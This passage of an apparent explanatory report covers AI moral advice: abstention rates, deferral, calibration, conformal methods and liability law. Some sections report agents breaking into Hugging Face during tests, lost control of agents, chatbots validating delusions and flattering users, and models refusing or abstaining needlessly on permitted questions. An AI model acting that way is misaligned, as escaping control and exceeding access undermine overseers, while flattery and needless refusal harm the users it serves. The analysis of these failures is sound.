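| 400 | 60% | 10 | 1.7% |

The first 200 abstentions prevent 70 errors and withhold 130 correct verdicts, while the next 200 prevent only 20 errors and withhold 180. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same diminishing returns in Chow's analysis.

If an AI errs in 10% of cases, abstaining on 200 cases at random would prevent about 20 errors but leave the error rate on the remaining cases at 10%. A fall in the number of errors therefore doesn't show that an AI is abstaining on the right cases. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%,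 but the second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% it was surest of. The paper recommends comparing error rates when models answer the same share of questions. A developer that reports a low rate of moral errors should also report how often its AI gave a verdict.

### Passing the hard cases to people

The 3.75% error rate covers only the 800 cases that the AI decides. If the AI defers the other 200 to people, the error rate of the whole system also depends on how many of those cases they get wrong.

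| People's error rate on the 200 deferred cases | Their errors | AI's errors | Error rate of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 30 | 5% |
| 30% | 60 | 30 | 9% |
| 35% | 70 | 30 | 10% |

The AI would have erred on 70 of these 200 cases (35%), so deferral reduces errors only if people err less often than that. People's average error rate on ordinary cases is a poor guide, because cases that are hard for the AI may be hard for people too. In the kidney studies, for example, people contradicted their own usual choice far more often on contested pairs than on clear ones. An organisation that relies on deferral should measure the human error rate on the deferred cases.

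People may also approve whatever the AI suggests. Suppose the AI attaches a tentative verdict to each deferred case. Reviewers would err on 10% of these cases if they thought about them, but they rubber-stamp half of the verdicts. They would make about 35 errors on that half and 10 on the rest, which raises the error rate of the whole system from 5% to 7.5%. If they rubber-stamped every verdict, the system's error rate would return to 10%.

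In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) warn that models that rarely defer may push people to decide where they would otherwise hesitate. They recommend logging abstentions so others can review them. An organisation could also hide the AI's tentative verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own, and sometimes attach a wrong verdict to a clear case to see whether the reviewer catches it.

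Deferral also takes people's time. If an AI received a billion moral questions a week and deferred 20% of them, people would have to decide 200 million cases. At ten minutes each, that would occupy more than 800,000 people full time. Deferral is therefore more practical for a hospital than for a popular chatbot, which can usually only suggest whom the user might ask.

### What conformal methods guarantee

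Chow's rule works badly if the AI's confidence is unreliable. Conformal methods avoid relying on stated confidence by setting the threshold from cases with known answers. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses one of these methods to limit confident errors, which are cases where the AI answers and is wrong. In outline, the method has three steps:

1. Collect a set of calibration cases with known answers.
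2. For each possible confidence threshold, count how many of these cases the AI would answer wrongly.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which (wrong answers + 1) / (cases + 1) is no higher than the target rate.

With 999 calibration cases and a target of 2%, the chosen threshold can allow at most 19 wrong answers, because an error on the next case would bring the total to 20 in 1,000, or 2%. On average, the chance that the AI will answer the next case wrongly is then at most 2%.

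This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the 2% is a share of all cases, including those on which the AI abstains. If it answers only 10% of cases, up to 20% of its verdicts could be wrong. An AI that always abstains meets any target, as *Pause and Reflect* acknowledges. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by bounding the chance that an answer is correct when the model gives one. The 2% is also an average, so the error rate can be higher for some groups of users.

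The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning roughly that the new case could have been any one of the calibration cases. The assumption fails if users start asking about new kinds of situations or try to trick the AI. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) drops the assumption and uses incoming feedback on the answers to update its rule for when to abstain. That would be difficult for moral advice, because a developer seldom finds out whether the advice was right.

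### Confident of what?

Conformal methods need known answers, and so does any test of calibration, which is how closely an AI's stated confidence matches how often it is right. But "90% confident that this is wrong" could mean a 90% chance that most people would agree, or a 90% chance that the verdict is correct. The difference hardly matters on clear cases, because near-unanimity among informed people is good evidence that they are right. When a case is contested, researchers can check whether most people agree with the verdict but not whether it is correct.

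Suppose an AI calls the act wrong in each of 100 contested cases, with 90% confidence every time. A survey finds that most people agree in 90 of them, so the AI is well calibrated as a forecaster of majority opinion. But the survey results would be the same whether the majority is right in all 100 cases, which would make the AI right in 90, or mistaken in all 100, which would make it right in only 10.

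*Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) similarly argues that, for any data labelled by annotators, the best available guarantee is about matching the annotators. A conformal guarantee of at most 2% moral error would therefore only limit how often the AI contradicts the people who labelled the calibration cases.

An AI's confidence is easy to test badly, even when it is treated only as a forecast of opinion. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue against using the majority's answer as the standard when people inherently disagree. Suppose people split 70/30 on every case and an AI gives the majority's verdict with 70% confidence. Its confidence matches the split exactly, but because its verdict always matches the majority's, the usual test would find it underconfident by 30 points. An AI that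 claimed 100% confidence in the same verdicts would get a perfect score. Baan and colleagues propose comparing the AI's probabilities with the human split on each case.

Conformal methods, which produce a set of possible answers meant to include the true one at a specified rate, have the same weakness. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) tested this on simulated data with known true labels. Calibrating the method to majority votes produced sets that included the true label much less often than the majority label.

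Another common measure of confidence is how often a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. This can mislead when several answers are acceptable. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), models became more accurate as the number of correct answers to a factual question rose, but their measured confidence fell because they alternated between correct answers. Similarly, an AI asked how to apologise could alternate between two good answers, look unsure by this measure, and abstain unnecessarily.

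On a contested case, an AI can predict how people would split instead of claiming a confidence that nobody can check. A survey can test a claim such as "About 70% of people would call this wrong," and the AI can be very confident that people are divided. The developer could then have the AI withhold its own verdict whenever it predicts a split closer than, say, 90/10.

### Do models hesitate where people do?

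Dickerson and colleagues compared how people and AI models from 2024–25 chose who should get a kidney. In one experiment, the models answered the same 14 questions as people in an earlier study, 60 times each. Each question described two patients by age, drinking habits and number of dependants. About 17% of the human answers went against the human majority, while 0.2–6% of a model's answers went against that model's most common choice.

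These figures show that the models varied less, not that they agreed with people. In one pair, both patients were 32, but one drank less and the other had more dependants. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro always chose the lighter drinker, while GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B always chose the one with more dependants. Anyone who measured confidence by repeating the question would conclude that all four models were certain.

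A single model predictably varies less than a group of people who disagree with one another. But swapping the order of the two patients changed some models' choices. Claude 3.5 Haiku's usual choice changed in 5 of the 14 pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's changed in none.

The researchers also offered a third option, flipping a coin. Models rarely chose it, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most often, did so much less than people did. Dickerson and colleagues then replaced the coin flip with other statements, such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", but models still rarely chose the third option. A coin flip avoids claiming that one patient deserves the kidney more, but it isn't quite the same as abstaining, since somebody still gets the kidney.

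A model's confidence in a moral judgment may depend more on the model than on the case. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, measured the probabilities that 32 open models assigned to the two options in 9,000 driverless-car dilemmas, 1,000 for each of nine features such as age or the number of people saved. Confidence varied more between models than between features. Most Gemma models were highly confident whatever the dilemma was about, while Llama models tended not to be. People, by contrast, strongly prefer to save more lives but are unsure whether a car should swerve or carry on. If developers let every model answer only when it was at least 95% confident, one model could answer nearly every case and another almost none, largely regardless of how hard the cases were.

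Kwon and colleagues also made the models less certain by randomly switching off 10% of the connections in their attention layers, the parts that relate words to one another. This moved 24 of the 32 models closer to average human preferences. This may be partly because models often exaggerate human preferences, and any noise weakens the exaggeration. The researchers warn that the noise makes individual decisions more variable and that it moved some preferences further from people's. They suggest that models learn uncertainty from their training data instead.

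Refusals aren't a reliable sign of difficulty either. In Huang's test of ten models on 20 dilemmas, about 4% of the main answers counted as refusals, nearly all on two dilemmas about veterinary care. With its reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 requests about these two dilemmas. It refused at a similar rate with its reasoning effort set low, but refused none with a fixed reasoning budget. Counts of refusals can also include sensible replies. In most of its replies that were counted as refusals, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite discussed the question, often about assisted suicide, but declined to give a numerical rating.

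### Can models learn when to abstain?

Dickerson and colleagues tried to teach four small and medium-sized open models when to flip a coin instead of choosing between kidney patients. They trained the models on 30 choices made by each of 132 people and tested them on another 10 from each person. None of the models had flipped a coin before training, and all of them did so fairly often afterwards. But over 60% of their coin flips were on choices where the person had picked a patient, and they didn't flip a coin in over 75% of the cases where the person had.

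Some of these mismatches were unavoidable because the models had no information about whose choice they were predicting. Suppose that for each pair of patients, a quarter of people flip a coin, and a model flips one at random a quarter of the time. The model matches the human rate, but in 75% of the cases where it flips a coin, the person chose a patient, and it misses 75% of people's coin flips. A fairer test would check whether models flip coins more often on the pairs where more people do.

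There is better evidence that models can act on their own confidence, though it comes from factual questions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. Its confidence in the first round was by far the best predictor of whether it would abstain in the second. To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. It abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and on 7% when they raised it.

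However, GPT-4o was poor at choosing which questions to skip. It abstained on 57% of them, but its accuracy on the rest rose only from 64% to 69%. The probabilities it assigned to its answers were much more informative, since a correct answer had a higher probability than an incorrect one about 90% of the time. If that held on these 1,000 questions, GPT-4o would have been more than 80% accurate if it had answered the same number of questions but chosen those with the highest probabilities. The prompt may have contributed to the poor result, because it warned that some questions might have no correct answer when all of them did.

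Telling a model to abstain when unsure can make it abstain far too often. Zong and colleagues gave models this instruction on factual questions, then asked for a best guess whenever a model abstained. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and withheld 53% of the answers it would have got right. Llama 3 8B answered 0.2% of the questions.

In their own method, they instead told the model the score for each outcome: 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p, the chance of being right, satisfies p − (1 − p) > 0.4, which means p is above 70%. They also asked the model to state its confidence and gave it principles such as telling the truth. GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of the questions and withheld only 19% of the answers it would have got right. But 36% of the answers it gave were wrong. A well-calibrated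 model that followed the 70% rule would have got less than 30% of its answers wrong.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 leading models 200 multiple-choice questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models scored better than the human tester on a measure that penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

Developers can also train a model to abstain, or can withhold its answer afterwards if confidence in it falls below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues compared these approaches on factual questions, using three small open models. One leading training method reduced errors, but mostly by improving the models' answers. When the trained models abstained, the original models would have answered wrongly 84% of the time. Applying a threshold to a good measure of confidence did equally well.

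The outside threshold was also easier to adjust. Retraining the models with different rewards for abstaining usually changed their coverage by less than five percentage points. Zhang and colleagues got the best results overall by training a model for accuracy and then adding an outside threshold. For moral advice, a hospital could then set a higher threshold than a general chatbot uses, without retraining the model. But both steps need questions with known answers, so for moral questions the approach best suits clear cases.

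### What to offer instead of a verdict

When an AI declines to judge, what it should do instead depends on why it is unsure. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes abstaining because a case is ambiguous from abstaining because it is unfamiliar. Assisted suicide is ambiguous however much an AI has read about it, so the AI can set out the main considerations and explain where informed people disagree. If a question is unfamiliar, such as one about a new medical technology, the AI may miss the most important consideration, so it would do better to say that the question is unfamiliar and suggest someone who knows the field.

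Other cases are hard only because a fact is missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its choice in about 16 of 100 dilemmas in the study by Shafiei and colleagues when the prompt included the bad consequences of each option. An AI could ask about such facts before giving a verdict. The models that Kilov and colleagues tested on short published stories were no worse than the public at identifying what further information would be useful. But every question delays the answer, so the AI should ask only if some plausible reply would change its advice. For example, it might ask whether anyone was hurt before advising a user whether to report a friend for shoving somebody.

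The AI can also suggest an option the user hasn't considered. If a teacher is torn between staying silent and reporting a friend for bullying students, the AI could suggest urging the friend to go to the head teacher first, and reporting the bullying if the friend doesn't. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compared compromises proposed by people and by models. GPT-5's compromises scored 95.5 for combining the values at stake, compared with 73.8 for people's. The scores for whether the people involved would cooperate were much closer, at 78.3 for GPT-5 and 75.5 for people.

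If the AI refuses, it should explain why. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites studies in which users generally preferred refusals that included an explanation and alternatives.

An AI can use any of these alternatives to dodge a question that has a clear answer. Someone who asks whether to stop and help the victim of a hit-and-run needs to hear "yes", and a balanced list of considerations would wrongly suggest that informed people disagree. Evaluators should therefore count needless abstentions on clear cases and weight them by severity, as they do errors. With the weights in the first example, 5 for abstaining and 100 for an error, twenty needless abstentions count as much as one wrong verdict.

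## Who is liable when an AI makes a moral mistake?

An AI that answers moral questions will sometimes be wrong, and liability law determines who pays for its mistakes. Because companies have to pay for some mistakes and not others, the law also sets an error rate they can accept, without any statute or judge having to specify one.

Suppose a counselling chatbot urges a user to confront her violent partner, and he injures her. Under negligence law, the developer pays if it failed to take reasonable care, for example by never testing how the chatbot handles domestic violence. Under strict product liability, the developer pays if the chatbot was defective and the defect caused the injury, even if the developer took reasonable care. Professional malpractice applies to people such as doctors and therapists, who pay if their work falls below the standard of their profession. If a therapist had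 relayed the chatbot's advice, a court would ask whether a competent therapist would have given it.

### The Hand formula

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that skipping a precaution is negligent when

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm it prevents × size of the harm

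Suppose a $2 check removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $5,000 harm. The check prevents $5 of harm on average, so skipping it is negligent. Skipping it would not be negligent if it cost $7.

Now suppose a chatbot's advice does $5,000 of harm in 3 of every 1,000 conversations, an expected loss of $15 per conversation. The $2 check would prevent one of the three errors, and a human review costing another $7 would prevent one more. A negligent company owes damages only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, but it would owe damages for every error under pure strict liability.

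| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Damages under negligence | Company's total under negligence | Damages under strict liability | Company's total under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $5 | $5 | $15 | $15 |
| Check only | $2 | $0 | $2 | $10 | $12 |
| Check and human review | $9 | $0 | $9 | $5 | $14 |

Under both rules, the company does best by buying the check and skipping the human review, which leaves an error rate of 2 in 1,000. That rate results from the prices rather than from anyone's decision about how much error to accept. If the price of human review fell below $5 per conversation, the rate would drop to 1 in 1,000.

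The people harmed bear the remaining $10 under negligence, while the company pays it under strict liability. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to look for cheaper precautions, whereas a victim suing for negligence has to show that a worthwhile precaution existed.

Real product liability is less strict than the version in the table, because the victim must prove a defect. American courts often decide whether a design was defective by weighing its risks against the cost of a safer one, which is close to Hand's test. A court might therefore leave victims to bear the harm from some of the remaining errors.

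The formula also requires a dollar value for the severity of each harm, and many moral mistakes don't have one. If a flattering reply ends a friendship and a court values the friendship at nothing, the formula doesn't justify spending anything on checks to prevent that loss.

Malpractice law mostly judges practitioners by what competent colleagues do. A radiologist who misses a tumour isn't liable if a careful colleague could easily have missed it too, so the tolerated error rate roughly follows the human one. Britain's "careful and competent" standard for self-driving vehicles works similarly. This kind of standard would be harder to apply to moral advice, since even clinical ethics consultants have no common body of references.

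### The reasonable robot

Strict liability can discourage a company from replacing people with a safer AI. Suppose human advisers make six harmful errors in 1,000 cases, one of them through carelessness, and an AI makes two in the same number of cases. If a court treats both of the AI's errors as defects, the company pays for two errors when it uses the AI. When it employs people, it pays only for the careless one, although they harm three times as many users.

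Ryan Abbott, a law professor, proposed a remedy in a 2018 article and developed it in his book *The Reasonable Robot* (2020). Under his proposal, a supplier would be liable only for negligence if it could show that its AI was safer than a reasonable person. The court would judge what the AI did, rather than how the company designed it, by asking whether a reasonable person would have done the same. Once such machines were in common use, courts would also judge people against them. Someone who caused harm that an AI would have avoided would be negligent, even if most people would have made the same mistake.

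Abbott's proposal aims to reduce accidents, but it would leave some victims worse off. A person harmed by one of the AI's two errors would have been compensated under strict liability, but might get nothing under his proposal. Part of the benefit would go to other people, who avoid harm because there are fewer accidents.

Judging one act at a time also suits people better than software. A tired adviser may be excused for misreading a message, but if a chatbot misreads the same phrase in a million conversations, a single correction could prevent all of the errors. Comparing the chatbot with one reasonable person would overlook that.

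The later stage, judging people against machines, is harsher still. Negligence law already holds clumsy people to a standard they struggle to meet, but most people can meet it most of the time. If the standard were an AI that nobody could match, a human adviser would in effect be strictly liable.

Liability is also harder to settle in contested moral cases, because people don't agree on which decisions are errors and so can't count them to show that the AI is safer. A doctor isn't careless just because she disagrees with an AI about assisted suicide, so the AI's verdict can't be the standard for judging hers.

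### Software becomes a product in the EU

The EU has chosen strict liability for software. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. But a substantially modified product counts as new, so a chatbot released in 2025 could come under the new rules after a large enough update.

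The European Union's *Liability for defective products*, adopted in 2024, covers AI systems whether they run on a device or in the cloud. It also covers products that a business supplies free of charge, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A judge has to decide what people are *entitled* to expect, so a survey in which they demand near-perfection wouldn't settle the matter. Several provisions bear on AI:

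- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes.
- Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that "AI can make mistakes" isn't enough.
- A better product does not by itself prove that an older one was defective, so Claude Opus 4.6 would not be defective just because Opus 4.7 was less sycophantic.

The person harmed must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This would be almost impossible if they had to explain why a language model gave a particular answer. Courts can therefore order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the person harmed need only show that the defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

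A company can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. Once researchers have published evidence of a bias in an AI model, such as a tendency to answer "no" to moral questions, the model's developer could hardly use this defence.

It's less clear how the Directive applies to a single piece of bad advice. The Directive treats software as a product, but not information such as the content of media files and e-books. A chatbot is software, but when it urges a user to confront a violent partner, its advice looks much like a passage in a self-help book. Courts may separate how a chatbot works from what it tells people, as an American judge has already done.

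### The American cases

That judge, Anne Conway, heard *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who had used the company's Character.AI chatbots. The company argued that its chatbot was a service that produced protected speech. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* reports that Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed in May 2025, including product liability and negligence. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that she treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned its design.

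Conway declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage of the case. The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that litigates such cases, reads her ruling more broadly, as putting chatbot output outside the First Amendment. Character.AI and Google, the other main defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so neither a jury nor an appeal court tested Conway's reasoning.

If other courts follow Conway, they will probably find it easier to hold developers liable for bias than for noise. If a chatbot consistently takes the user's side, a plaintiff can trace that pattern to its training. A single strange verdict that the chatbot might not repeat looks more like the expression that Conway distinguished from the design.

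The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, are suing OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). On 3 February, the Superior Court's order *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) placed *Raine v. OpenAI* in a coordinated group of about a dozen cases. By 1 December the group had grown to 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

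Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service. If courts agree, the families could pursue only claims that don't depend on a defective product, such as negligence. California judges have disagreed about whether other online platforms are products, according to the National Law Review.

Some of the people harmed never used the chatbot. Suzanne Adams's son killed her and then himself, and the family alleges that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. A federal judge let the family's suit proceed alongside a related state case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The outcome could matter for moral advice in general, because the person an AI wrongly condemns is often not the one who asked for advice.

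The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved that October, limits the defenses available to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, these defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". For example, a developer sued over an agent that sent the police a false tip could not argue that the agent had acted on its own. The developer could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that the tip didn't cause it, or that someone else was partly to blame.

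California's AB 316 does not make anyone liable without a separate ground such as negligence. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, labour unions supported the bill, while the technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

### States as plaintiffs

State governments can sue without waiting for an injured person to do so. The Florida Attorney General's Office announced the first such case in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Eight more states filed separate but largely identical suits on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

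California followed on 16 November by suing OpenAI over its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The attorney general calls OpenAI's practices a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

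Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. California is seeking court orders, repayment of profits and a penalty of $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation of the state's unfair competition law.

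The size of that penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 53 undisclosed incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe $265,000 in total. If one misleading promise counted as a separate violation for each of a million users, they would owe $5 billion.

Congress has not passed a general law on AI liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time this Congress ends in January 2027.

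### Wrongs without damages

Many of the moral errors in earlier sections would give nobody a successful claim. Under the EU Directive, compensation is available only for death or personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Psychological harm counts if it is medically recognised and certified. Here is how that list would apply if a defective AI caused each harm:

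| What the AI did | Resulting harm | Covered by the Directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged a user to stop taking a medicine | Illness | Yes |
| Reinforced a user's delusions | A certified psychiatric illness | Yes |
| Deleted a family's photos without permission | Lost personal data | Yes |
| Called a user's partner abusive without good evidence | A separation and ordinary distress | No |
| Rejected a job applicant because of her age | A lost job | No |
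| Gave a contemptuous answer about a religious group | Offence | No |

The Directive expressly excludes discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial loss, though people can still claim for these under other laws. American negligence law also offers little compensation for hurt feelings alone. A false statement of fact about a named person may be defamatory, but an unfair opinion usually isn't.

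The damage list therefore gives developers a strong reason to prevent advice that leads to a suicide, but almost no reason to stop a chatbot from siding with users who are in the wrong. This is partly sensible, since courts couldn't hear a claim about every tactless reply. But a small wrong repeated across a billion conversations can do great harm even if no single instance is worth a lawsuit.

Discrimination law fills part of the gap, because a rejected applicant doesn't need a physical injury to sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could be sued as an agent of the employers that used its software. In 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants too.

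Under guidelines that American agencies adopted in 1978, there is generally evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If a hiring tool accepts 60% of men and 42% of women, the ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, which is below 0.80. The employer may still justify the tool by showing that it is related to the job.

The four-fifths rule limits inequality between groups, not error. A tool that wrongly rejected half of all qualified men and half of all qualified women could pass. Discrimination law also doesn't help people whom an AI treats unfairly for reasons unrelated to a protected characteristic.

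In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims based on fault easier, which could have covered discrimination. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, leaving these claims mainly to national law.

### What mock jurors make of error rates

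When a professional uses an AI, a jury may judge the professional by what the AI found. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, which appeared in the journal *NEJM AI*. They asked more than 1,300 people to consider a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They varied whether the radiologist had used an AI and whether the AI had also missed the abnormality.

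Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants saw radiologists as more culpable if the AI had found what they missed. Bernstein thinks this could leave a radiologist who uses AI worse off than one who misses the same thing without it.

Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* found that telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient towards the radiologist. This leniency is reasonable. If half of an AI's warnings are false alarms, a careful radiologist has to overrule many of them, so overruling one that turns out to be correct is weak evidence of carelessness. Jurors who aren't told the error rate know only that the AI was right in this case.

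How the radiologist used the AI mattered too. In a follow-up study, mock jurors considered a case in which the AI flagged a brain scan as abnormal but the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleeding. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan once, but only 53% did when the radiologist had read it twice. The patient's outcome was the same in both cases, so jurors seem to have judged the radiologist's care as well as the result.

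Jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate, so they may not react as people do when reading a hypothetical case. If they do, people who supervise an AI have a reason to agree with it, because wrongly overruling it looks worse than wrongly following it. Reviewers would then be more likely to rubber-stamp the cases an AI defers to them. An organisation could reduce this pressure by recording the AI's known error rates in each file, where a court would later find them.

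### Liability for answers, but not for silence

Developers may respond to liability by having their AI refuse too often. Suppose one kind of advice is worth $8 to the average user, but one answer in 1,000 does $5,000 of harm that no affordable check could prevent. Each answer then does $5 of harm on average, for a net benefit of $3. But if the company earns $1 per answer and must pay for all the harm, it loses $4 per answer, so it will have the AI refuse, and users will lose the $3 net benefit.

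A company that charged for the advice could cover its losses, because users would pay up to $8. Free chatbots can't recover losses this way. Under a negligence rule, the company would owe nothing and would keep answering, but the unlucky user would bear the whole $5,000 loss.

Developers are seldom held liable for a needless refusal. The user may never learn what a good answer would have changed, and developers of general chatbots usually have no duty to advise. There may be exceptions in the EU, where courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. A chatbot sold for suicide prevention might therefore be defective if it refused to talk to someone in danger.

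Liability can also push developers to intervene. The family in the newest of the 33 coordinated cases alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted the emergency services. A developer worried about such claims might contact the police too readily, and false alarms can also cause harm.

One option is a safe harbour, which protects companies from some claims if they meet set conditions. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would shield developers from many civil suits when professionals such as doctors use their AI, provided the developers publish details of how it works and where it fails. The Act would leave the doctor facing the claim and wouldn't cover a chatbot that advises the public directly. A safe harbour designed for moral advice could require low rates of both grave errors and needless refusals on clear cases, so that developers couldn't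 qualify by refusing everything difficult.

Insurance addresses a different cause of refusal, the fear of one enormous court judgment. If one conversation in a million leads to a $2 million claim, a company with 10 million conversations a year should expect about ten claims, which works out to $2 per conversation. An insurer could turn that risk into a predictable premium and charge less for a system that made fewer errors in tests. But insurers rely on claims being largely independent, as most car crashes are, and a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims in the same week.

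Reporting duties give a company less reason than liability does to have its AI refuse requests, because the company doesn't have to pay for each bad answer. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which include breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Once the rules for those systems apply, providers could have to report discriminatory hiring decisions, which the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover.

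Reports can also become evidence against the company that files them, which discourages it from looking for its own mistakes. American aviation has a partial solution. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it.

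## Is matching human performance the right benchmark?

Under the parity standard, an AI is acceptable once it errs no more than people do. The main argument for this standard is that rejecting a better system also harms people. If counsellors give gravely wrong advice in 30 of every 1,000 cases and an AI does so in 20, keeping the AI out means ten more people per thousand are gravely misadvised. Those ten are easy to overlook because nobody can identify them among the 30.

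### What refusal costs

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled 500 possible futures for American roads to estimate the harm from delaying self-driving cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of these futures in detail.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
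| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every future the researchers modelled, and in most of them it also saved more in the near term. However, the cars in the early scenario go from 10% safer to about 90% safer by 2035. The researchers expect cars to improve faster when more of them are on the road, so much of the benefit depends on learning from use.

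An AI that gives moral advice may not learn in the same way. A crash tells a developer that something went wrong, but a developer seldom finds out that a user wrongly left her husband, and users tend to rate flattering replies highly. The case for releasing a barely better adviser early is therefore weaker than the case for releasing a barely better car. Even for cars, Kalra thought the right moment probably lay somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", because a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry. (RAND discloses that her spouse was president of a robotics start-up, and says this had no influence on the research.)

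Parity also looks more attractive when people perform badly. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that armed robots could never be perfectly ethical but could behave better than soldiers, because they don't need to shoot first to protect themselves, feel no fear or anger, and could report abuses by others. He cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, for example by hitting or kicking them unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect.

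These figures show that the human baseline in war is poor, but they don't give a rate that a robot could be tested against, because they are counts of people who admitted to an act, not the share of decisions that were wrong. Arkin also had no robot to compare with the soldiers, so the argument is about what to do if such a robot is ever built.

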